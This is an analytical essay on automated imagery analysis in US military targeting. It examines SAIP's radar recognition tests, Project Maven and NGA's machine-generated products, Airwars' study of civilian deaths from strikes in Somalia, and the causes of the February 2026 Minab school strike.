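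Novak and colleagues worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which led the development of SAIP's recognition software. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (1998), by their colleagues Sisterson, Delaney and others, treats the five minutes as a design goal, based on studies of how quickly a report must go out to catch a mobile missile launcher. It also puts the delay in existing systems at five to fifteen minutes, not thirty. The two papers may be measuring different things, but the improvement in speed looks much smaller against the lower estimate.

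The software searched for strong radar echoes, measured each object's size and shape, and discarded objects that did not resemble vehicles. Other programs checked the terrain and looked for changes since the last image and for groups of vehicles arranged like a military unit. The software then sharpened the image of each remaining object and compared it with stored radar images of known vehicles. Analysts saw the proposed type, a confidence value, the sharpened image and the stored images that matched best. They could add, change or delete detections before sending a report. This semiautomated step was well designed because analysts could see the basis for each proposed label.

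The two analysts had little time to look for anything the software had missed. A new scene arrived about once a minute, so each analyst had about two minutes per scene. At the radar's planned rate of coverage, a scene showed about 140 square kilometers. To search all of it, an analyst would have had to work nearly three times as fast as the students who searched southeastern China by eye, and the students had larger targets, whole missile bases rather than single vehicles. The full image was available, but the analysts must have depended on the software's cues.

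Novak and colleagues tested the software without analysts on 1,528 radar images of vehicles and about 30 square kilometers of ground with no targets.

| Stage | Real vehicles kept | False alarms per square kilometer | False alarms left in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find strong radar echoes | 95% | 30 | 905 |
| Discard objects unlike vehicles | 90% | about 1 | 30 |
| Compare with stored vehicle images | about 80% | about 0.1 | 3 |

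Each filter removed at least 90 percent of the remaining false alarms but also rejected some real vehicles. At the final rate, a Global Hawk's daily coverage would still produce about 14,000 false reports. The complete system had more filters, such as the terrain check, and might have done better. But all the test images came from one radar at one Army post in Alabama. For wooded country near towns, Sisterson and colleagues planned for 110 false alarms per square kilometer after the first stage, nearly four times the rate in the test.

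The software was weaker at naming vehicles. On images with one-meter resolution, which it sharpened first, it was right about 73 percent of the time. The engineers accepted a drop to 70 percent to get a version that ran about 30 times faster, because the five-minute goal left little time for computing. The test also included 244 images of a Humvee, an American light truck that was not among the stored vehicles, so the correct answer was "unknown". The software gave that answer for 93 of them and labeled 101 as a tracked armored personnel carrier.

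Sharper images largely solved this problem. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, the software correctly labeled 223 of the 244 Humvee images as unknown, and its overall score rose to 96 percent. SAIP's analysts could order such an image by sending the radar back for a closer look. That may have been the most valuable part of the human step, because a second image adds information, without which an analyst may repeat the software's mistake.

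In March and April 1997 the developers took SAIP to two large military exercises and fed it radar images from a U-2 aircraft. It handled 1,529 batches of images in just under 24 hours of collection, or about one a minute, the rate its designers had intended. Sisterson and colleagues report that it ran reliably and that the analysts seemed pleased with it. They don't report how many vehicles the analysts found, missed or misidentified, although the exercise staff presumably knew where the vehicles were.

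The way the Pentagon judged such projects may explain the omission. SAIP was an "advanced concept technology demonstration", in which commanders try out a prototype for two to four years before the Pentagon decides whether to buy more. *The Department of Defense's Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations* (Joseph and Schmidt, 1998) describes the aim as finding out whether a system meets commanders' needs. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later concluded in *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) that the Pentagon had no specific criteria for evaluating the results. SAIP was not among the 24 projects the GAO reviewed, but without set criteria, evaluators can easily count a demonstration as a success because its users were satisfied.

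### How a detection moves through Maven

Maven is now two products. NGA runs NGA Maven, which analyzes imagery and video. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office runs the Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to share many kinds of data, as Breaking Defense explains. Detections from NGA Maven also feed other military software.

The first step is detection, in which models mark possible objects in incoming images. An object may occupy a tiny fraction of the picture. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, put the output at millions of detections a day. Reviewing one million detections at ten seconds each would take about 350 analysts a full working day, so NGA also uses AI to help sift them. People can't be examining every detection, so software must be deciding which ones most analysts never see. By the definitions used here, that part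 of the process is fully automated, although people remain in charge of targeting in Maven as a whole.

The second step is display. The Maven Smart System shows detections alongside other intelligence and information about friendly forces. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports an estimate by the Pentagon's AI chief that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. Staff no longer have to copy coordinates from one program to another, which saves time and removes a source of error but also gives them fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

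Next, a person confirms what the object is, a step the military calls positive identification. It includes distinguishing combatants from civilians. In *Transforming Terrain*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Whitworth says NGA's role is to tell the person who will authorize an attack how confident the agency is. He also says Maven informs that person of "levels of confidence". These could be different things, because an analyst's confidence may reflect years of watching a site, while a model's confidence is a score that can be badly wrong in a new place. A commander who sees "95 percent" needs to know whether it came from an analyst or a model.

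In the last step, target development, staff decide whether the object is a valid target under the rules of engagement and the commander's objectives, then look for a suitable weapon and an aircraft or other unit to deliver it. Maven puts this information in the same interface, so a confirmed detection can move quickly toward an attack. Whitworth did not know whether the process would eventually become autonomous. He thought autonomy was "not an American way of war" for offensive operations but was probably acceptable for defensive ones.

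The analyst's confirmation is the main check on what the image shows. People later in the process may ask whether attacking a missile launcher is lawful and useful, but unless they reopen the image, they have to trust the analyst's identification.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figures for Maven's efficiency come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that a team of about 20 people had matched the work of a targeting cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whitworth repeated the comparison in a 2025 speech, adding that the Iraq cell had long been the standard for efficiency in US military history and that the new team had matched or exceeded it.

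| Figure | Where it comes from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | 18th Airborne Corps | How the corps measured performance; error rates; staff working elsewhere |
| Time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from "hours to minutes" | One unit in one exercise | The actual times; how many targets were correct |
| Delay in running the models improved 80 percent in a year | NGA's own measurement | Any effect on accuracy |
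| 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January 2025 | NGA's own count | How much they use it, and for what |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | A goal of Army leaders | Whether any unit has achieved it |

The staffing comparison reflects much more than the effect of AI. Between 2003 and 2024 the military also gained faster networks, better digital maps and more precise location data. A team that put all of its information in one display would have needed fewer people even if an analyst had marked every object by hand. The comparison also leaves out the people outside the targeting cell who label images for Maven, maintain its software and retrain it. When Maven failed to find Russian tanks in the Ukrainian snow, staff and contractors outside any targeting cell had to fix it.

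A hundredfold reduction in staff is so large that even if the 20 people relied on another 200 elsewhere, the saving would be about 90 percent. The figures are strong evidence that Maven lets a small staff handle far more targets, but almost no evidence that the targets are better chosen. Whitworth called distinguishing combatants from civilians the most vital part of targeting, but then said the best measure of the year's progress was how quickly the models ran.

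A 20-person team that met the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which includes rejecting targets as well as choosing them, would have little time to check each one. If all 20 worked only on these decisions and each handled different ones, they would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to agree on each decision, they would have 36 seconds. That is enough time to look at a box around a tank and reject an obvious mistake, but hardly enough to compare several years of images or find out who uses a building. In the older Bloomberg figures, soldiers recognized tanks more accurately than Maven did, which suggests that even a quick look was useful at the time.

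The Army could measure the detector's contribution directly by having two teams of the same size run the same exercise with the same display, one with automatic detections and one without. The exercise staff would count each team's correct, wrong and missed targets. Repeating the exercise with detections going straight into target development would show how many errors the confirmation step catches and how much time it takes.

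NGA is also moving detection closer to the front. Its GAMBLER system lets troops train a model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months, and sends detections to handheld devices carried by soldiers down to the platoon level. Soldiers can sometimes check a detection by eye, which an analyst in Virginia can't do, but they may have no chance to do so under fire.

### NGA's machine-generated products

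NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" is the clearest public case of fully automated imagery intelligence, at least for products where software both interprets the image and sends out the result. Whitworth said in June 2025 that every AI-generated product carries the label and that these products reach combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president. He wanted the label to help them assess the risk and ask questions.

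NGA would not show Breaking Defense the template or its full text. Outsiders know that the template includes a matrix of exploitation and dissemination, but not whether the label also identifies the model or gives an error rate. NGA also has not published a list of the types of product that carry the label.

Software also fills in the label, using information included with the product, so the label is only as accurate as the system's record of what people did. If an analyst opens an image for two seconds and presses "approve", the system could correctly record that a person took part in the exploitation, but a reader would reasonably imagine a much more careful check.

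Whitworth said that a person "may" need to check work on targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he had used the same three terms to sum up NGA's entire mission, so the exceptions, taken literally, would cover nearly everything the agency does. How much checking NGA requires depends on how its managers interpret "may", and the agency has not published a rule.

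The agency's mapmaking shows how far automation has gone in a less contentious area. Whitworth reported in May 2025 that NGA had produced 7,500 new maps, covering all of Latin America, in about seven and a half weeks. He said the job would have taken seven and a half years under the old process. The time for one map fell from about two months to 20 minutes, which is more than 4,000 times faster, but the whole project became only about 50 times faster because people had previously worked on many maps at once. The project's speedup is the better measure of what NGA gained. Whitworth called the new maps safe, usable and readable, but did not mention whether cartographers checked each one or how many errors they found.

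The one error figure in his speech was for a system that processes maritime safety messages. The system, with 1,100 automated messages a day, reduced data-entry errors by 35 percent compared with manual methods. He gave no starting rate, so errors could have fallen from 20 in a thousand to 13, or from two to 1.3. The figure also concerns text, not image interpretation. NGA has released no hit rates, false-alarm rates or counts of corrections for machine-generated imagery reports.

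NGA continues to ask for more automation. In March 2026 it requested software for automated feature extraction (tracing roads, buildings and other features from imagery), and in July it requested worldwide change detection. These requests are not evidence of what the agency has in operation.

#### Accrediting a model

NGA's main safeguard for unreviewed output is to approve the model in advance. The agency began a pilot program for this, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, in August 2024. It developed legal and ethical standards and criteria for a "model card", a standard description of a model. By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one used in NGA Maven and one developed by another intelligence organization. Whitworth invited others to apply and promised a quick, repeatable process, unlike the military's burdensome approvals for new software.

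Testing and approving a model before use can replace some human review of its results. If a model has accurately counted parked aircraft in thousands of realistic images, a person who glances at each new count may add little. Engineers can also test the model on rare and difficult cases that a reviewer might not see for months.

But an accredited model can still make errors on particular images, and NGA has not published the places, seasons or sensors for which its accreditations are valid. Accreditation will be harder if, as the agency plans, troops can train a new model in an afternoon with GAMBLER, because an approval process that takes weeks will either delay the model or approve only the original version. One solution would be to accredit the retraining method and require each new version to pass a short automatic test on local images before its results could go out unchecked.

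#### What a label can replace

A label saying that nobody has looked at the image lets the reader, rather than the agency, decide whether an alert should be checked. In the case of the airfield alert that reported thirteen fighters when there were twelve, a commander who sees the label can ask an analyst to look at the image. Without the label, the commander might assume an analyst had approved the alert. The label may be all the protection needed for a reader who only wants to decide where to point a satellite next.

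The commander still doesn't know that one of the thirteen "fighters" is a decoy and another is a maintenance stand. An analyst with the image might see this in seconds, but the secretary of defense will probably have neither the image nor the training to read it. The experiments with West Point cadets and with dot pictures gave mixed evidence on whether people use reliability information well. Readers may also stop noticing a label after seeing the same one on hundreds of correct reports.

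The label can get lost when an analyst cites the count of thirteen in a longer report or a program copies it into a database, and the next reader may see only the number. NGA could prevent this by attaching the label to the count itself, not just to the page around it.

If the software overlooks six new fighters, it sends no alert, so there is no product to label "machine-generated" and readers get no warning of the miss. NGA could measure how often this happens by adding images of known aircraft, as in the launcher example, and publish the rate without revealing which objects its models miss.

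### Somalia before and after Maven

Speed and staffing matter to the armed forces, but the people living where they operate have a greater stake in whether the system reduces mistaken attacks. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in conflicts, tried to examine this in November 2026 in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of US strikes in Somalia. According to Katrina Manson's reporting, the military introduced Maven there, at Baledogle air base, in December 2017. The Intercept also published the analysis, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

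The analysis simply compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The table's counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's article. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
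| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven could still have contributed to the 35 deaths from additional strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. A more accurate system can cause more civilian deaths if it leads to enough additional attacks.

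The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weaker. The proportions in the table correspond to about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones. A difference that size could easily arise by chance.

The rules for strikes also changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded US special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically. According to The War Horse, he said the old standard required more evidence before a strike, including informants, drone video and intercepted communications.

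Checks on individual strikes seem to have been looser in Somalia as well. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a man with experience of US strikes recalls that a target in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, while in Africa the requirements were lower and inconsistent. The Trump administration also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these factors could have increased civilian deaths even without AI.

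Maven's effect is especially hard to separate from that of the new rules because the "before" period includes about 16 months under the old rules and eight under the new ones. Airwars could compare only those eight months with the period after Maven's arrival, since the looser rules applied in both. That would remove the largest known difference, but eight months may include too few strikes for a firm result, and commanders may have taken time to use their new freedom. Another useful comparison would be a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was absent.

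Even then, researchers wouldn't know which strikes Maven had influenced, because the military classifies that information. If Maven contributed to only ten of the 153 strikes, researchers could learn almost nothing from the totals about whether it helped or harmed. The Intercept acknowledges that the secrecy makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large enough sample of cases.

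The Pentagon and Airwars also disagree about how many civilians died. US Africa Command recorded 14 allegations of civilian harm in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The outlet found signs that the command might be counting all men of military age as combatants. In 2017 General Stephen Townsend, who then commanded the coalition in Iraq and Syria and later led Africa Command, wrote that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current. Airwars' totals depend on local reports, which can make them too high or too low. For the comparison, it matters more whether the quality of reporting changed after December 2017. If reporters and residents began to document strikes more thoroughly as the campaign grew, some of the apparent increase would be due to better records.

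Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, defended the program when Airwars and The Intercept asked for comment. A spokesperson called its technology critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars occur, and argued that the US military was now better prepared to fight responsibly and precisely. The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, includes no figures on civilian harm, and it may describe a different product from the one in the study. Google, Maven's first main technology partner, withdrew in 2018 and Palantir took over, so the software that arrived in Somalia in 2017 was an early version of a program that has since changed greatly.

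Shabibi's narrower conclusion that these records provide no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm is sound. The records also don't show that it increased harm, although The Intercept's headline could easily give that impression. The study can't show whether human approval made strikes safer, because people approved attacks both before and after Maven arrived, and nobody outside the military knows how carefully they checked its detections.

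The Pentagon could answer much of this by identifying which strikes began with an AI detection and comparing them with other strikes under the same rules, even if the study were confidential. Outsiders now have less information than they did in 2017. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, even as its strikes reached a record number.

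## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base and that US intelligence records still listed as military. American staff had used the Maven Smart System to plan that day's attacks, so people soon asked whether automation had contributed to the mistake.

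The missiles probably hit the place planners had chosen. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data that labeled the school building itself as military. These findings were preliminary, but the evidence that the strike was American is strong. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a video the Times verified shows one hitting the base next door. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that CNN judged missile fragments photographed at the school to be consistent with a Tomahawk, but could not confirm where they had landed.

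On October 23, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved, and the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the New York Times, CNN, AP and Bloomberg. Some of these sources may work for organizations that share the blame. The satellite images are firmer evidence, but they can't show who looked at them before the strike.

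### How many people died

Iran kept most foreign reporters out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and the explosions left many remains unrecognizable. Early death tolls came from Iranian officials. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) gives one of them, and *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) gives CNN's later figure. Airwars spent months identifying victims from public sources, and AP included the results in its July reconstruction of the strike, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

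| Who counted | Killed | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials | At least 175, most of them children | The New York Times |
| Iranian health officials | More than 165 | Allam |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| Airwars | 157 people it could name (123 children and 34 adults); 157 to 168 in total | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| A UN mission | 157 | EconoTimes |

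AP reports 168 as state media's figure for all deaths, while CNN reports it as the number of children killed. AP's version fits Airwars' upper estimate, so CNN's total of 182 may count some adults twice. Airwars' count of 157 is the best minimum because the group could name each person.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported that two hit the school and its grounds, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three hits, the second on a prayer room where children were sheltering. AP could not verify how many struck the school. If there was a pause between hits, someone might have been able to examine the first hit before the next missile arrived.

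### From naval base to target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Common Dreams, which cites CNN. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were also gone, and that the site had gained three public entrances, play areas and a sports field. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter opposed to the Trump administration, summarizes Bloomberg's September investigation, which dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017 and describes a 2018 image with a soccer pitch and playground markings. An image from December 2025 apparently shows people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report on CNN's findings.

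The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, continued to label the building as military. The agency oversees the military's target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA, which had focused on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. For the record to change, someone would have had to decide that a minor naval site deserved attention.

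In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the target database, so the information never reached the people who developed targets. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery had not spread sufficiently among agencies and staffs. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, reports that a "surveillance tool" picked up the changes, so it is unclear whether the analyst found them unaided or software pointed them out. Either way, the finding was correct, and sharper images or better detection software would not have put it in the target database.

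By early 2026 Central Command had a large list of possible targets and little time to check it. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites the Washington Post's report that staff had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. CNN's sources described continual pressure from Pentagon leaders to supply targets quickly. Analysts updated information on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats first, and the information on many lower-priority targets was still old when the war began.

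According to CNN's sources, both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that information on the Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two sources said they did so for "expediency". No published account suggests that the warnings identified the building in Minab as a school.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. The table lists the steps at which a person or system could have caught the error.

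| Step | What reportedly happened | Who or what could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the images | An analyst noticed the change in 2019 | The analyst did catch it |
| Update the database | The finding stayed in a separate tool | DIA staff, or an automatic link between the systems |
| Maintain the list of protected sites | The Pentagon office updating it stopped work | Civilian-protection staff |
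| Develop the target | Central Command used the old record | Its targeting officers, with recent imagery from NGA |
| Respond to the age warnings | Commanders bypassed them | The commanders, or software that blocked old entries |
| Vet the intelligence | Whether anyone requested this optional step is unclear | Intelligence analysts |
| Assemble the strike list | Staff worked in minutes, and Maven raised no alert about Minab | Staff with time to open an image, or a consistency check in Maven |
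| Review before launch | Nobody stopped the strike | Human reviewers, with image-comparison software if they asked for it |

Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the DIA's old classification would not have discovered the mistake. Nor would anyone else who approved the strike after reading only the record, so several people could have signed off on the target without anyone checking the building again.

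### Whether anyone misread an image

The remedy depends on whether the image was misread or never checked. If an analyst or a program mistook the school for a naval building in a clear, recent picture, the agency needs better training or software for interpreting images. Better interpretation would not have helped if nobody opened the picture.

The public evidence mostly points to skipped checks. The 2019 analyst interpreted the site correctly, and no published account describes a detector classifying the school as military. The military label came from an earlier period, when it was probably right, and officers then treated it as current.

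Some evidence suggests a misreading. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that officials had failed to recognize "subtle changes in satellite imagery". According to The Decoder's summary of the Bloomberg report, reviewers also assessed the building several times, but nobody updated the database afterward. They may have examined images and missed the change, or they may have checked only the written record.

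The age of the imagery makes the question harder to settle. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the pictures were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019. The playground markings were already visible in 2018, so a person studying a clear picture from 2019 should have had a good chance of recognizing a school. Either someone studied the picture and missed the school, or the picture was on file and nobody studied it. A rule requiring newer images might not have helped in the second case.

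According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally look again at a preselected target like this one in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel. This procedure is weak because the software looks for changes only after a person suspects one, and a reviewer who sees a single picture labeled as part of a naval base has little reason to ask. Running the comparison on every fixed target would have removed the need for suspicion, but someone would still have had to examine the results, most of which would presumably have been new sheds, roads and parked trucks.

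Analysts seem to have had time for a quick look at every target. At two minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or one day for four or five analysts. Spending half an hour per target to compare old and new images would take 500 hours, or one day for about 63 analysts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and NGA have dozens and perhaps hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands. These analysts had other work, and the full target list may have been several times longer than the list for the first day's strikes. But the targets were fixed sites that analysts could have checked over weeks, and the United States had some control over when the war started.

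### The check that staff expected from Maven

Bloomberg reported that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but that it did not. How many people expected this is not public. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and after the strike it added functions for that purpose. This suggests that these personnel were relying on an automated check that did not exist.

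This misunderstanding is easy to fall into. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources in one display, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Combining sources in a display doesn't mean comparing them, and the 2019 finding may not have been in the display at all. But a user could reasonably suppose that a system holding so much information would detect contradictions between sources. The absence of an alert would then have reassured users without giving them any information, a danger that also appeared in the experiments on automation bias.

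Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile fully with CNN's. If the software for developing targets had built-in warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources said, staff should not have needed another warning from Maven. The two outlets may have been describing different people, with senior commanders bypassing the database warnings and more junior staff relying on Maven. Or the warnings may not have carried over when a target moved from the database into Maven. The Pentagon could settle this by disclosing what users saw when they opened the Minab entry.

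The simplest form of the missing check would compare the date of the intelligence with a fixed limit. The databases apparently did something like this already, but when a large share of a list is out of date, a warning on every old entry doesn't help anyone choose which to examine first. A more useful check would compare each entry with public information. The school had appeared online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. An alert for Minab could have read "possible school", which is much harder to dismiss than "information more than five years old".

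### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

According to law professor Rebecca Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the Pentagon began an effort to reduce civilian harm in August 2022 and hired about 166 people for it. Its plan called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and using AI to lower the risk to them. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

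The cuts also affected the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the office had been updating these lists until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

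That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The building had been a school since about 2016, but in the years before the cuts the program did not get that into the records that target developers used. Bryant said the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he worked there. A larger staff might have reached Minab by 2026, or it might still have been working on other countries. Still, a team of ten at Central Command could have examined far more of the targets than one person. Its members would also have been looking specifically for civilians, while the rest of the staff were under pressure to produce targets.

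Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As civilian harm from special operations missions fell, the share of successful missions rose. This counts against the idea that checks of this kind only hinder fighting, though it doesn't prove that protecting civilians caused the missions to succeed, since better intelligence would improve both.

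### People, software or the Pentagon

The first explanations from officials blamed people. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably a human mistake of a kind common in war. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed those who gather intelligence and analyze satellite pictures for target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in more information than current human-led systems.

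This explanation accounts well for the false label, which was in the database before Maven existed, but less well for what happened later. The claim that AI could have prevented the strike concerns software that someone might have run, such as an internet search or a comparison of images, whereas the software that staff did use apparently raised no alert. Both accounts also appeared in March, months before Bloomberg described what investigators had found about the use of Maven.

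According to Bloomberg's September report, investigators concluded that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", names only one of the four causes. The public doesn't know how much weight investigators gave to each cause or what they meant by overreliance. They may have meant that staff trusted Maven to find bad data, that commanders set a pace only software could sustain, or both.

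Palantir denied that its product was at fault, saying that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike. The company has a financial interest in this conclusion, but its claim about the data is consistent with everything published so far. That claim leaves open whether Maven was well designed for its users. A supplier that knows staff will use its display to approve targets can show the age of each record prominently, even if another organization has to keep the record current. Palantir may have done this, but no one outside the military has described the screen.

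EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Pentagon officials say Maven does not independently select targets and human commanders decide on strikes. Both statements can be true, since software can propose a site from an old record and a person can approve it. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his opinion, not a finding from the inquiry, and it does not cover what that person examined. Someone who approved the target using the same outdated label would have repeated the database's mistake instead of checking it.

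Crootof thinks the argument about AI distracts from the Pentagon's choices. In her view, the Defense Department had a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, had scrapped the work meant to improve it, and already had the tools to use AI responsibly. She also doubts that putting a person in the loop is enough, because people defer to machines and may misread their displays. If she is right, removing Maven alone would not have made a mistake like the Minab strike much less likely.

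However, Crootof also argues that AI increases the speed and scale at which bad data produces bad results. Just Security raises the possibility, for investigators to examine, that Maven or a similar tool "laundered" an old misclassification by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. An entry whose age would be obvious in a 1980s database may look recently confirmed on a modern map with a suggested weapon beside it.

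How much Maven contributed depends on what people used to do in the hours it saved. If they mostly copied coordinates between programs, saving that time did not reduce safety. If they checked recent images, called the analyst responsible for the site and argued about doubtful entries, the faster process removed the steps most likely to reveal a school. Bloomberg's description includes vetting as well as list-building, which suggests that at least some checking disappeared. But slower processes also produced bad target lists. Bloomberg reported that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

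The most convincing explanation at present is that people were more to blame than Maven. People left the false label in place for about ten years, and commanders reportedly chose to proceed despite warnings. Maven probably helped them act on a long, poorly checked list in a single day. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Such a shortage gives an organization more reason to automate targeting, but it also means fewer people would notice when the automated system leaves something out.

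### The unpublished investigation

The military quickly established that it had probably hit the school. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which cover questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target, according to Cohen. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which officials expected to include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, NPR reported through Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a version of the report in April, and Central Command has held the report since.

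By early July, the DIA had not begun the third stage of damage assessment, in which its analysts usually study all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not proceed together, but one of Cohen's sources disagreed. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted the interview material to a few officers, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

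The official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That fits the sequence of events, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not publish an interim account. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described the operation in less than a month. Lawmakers publicly demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late September the military had not officially accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

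Lawyers have also examined which checks people skipped. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security reached a similar view of the duty to verify targets, but thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely without evidence that someone knew the building was a school. It considered a military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. Its analysis assumed that no one had specifically warned commanders, so CNN's later report of bypassed warnings may strengthen a case for dereliction. However, a warning that a record was old would not by itself show that anyone knew the building was a school. The UN mission went further than Just Security and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

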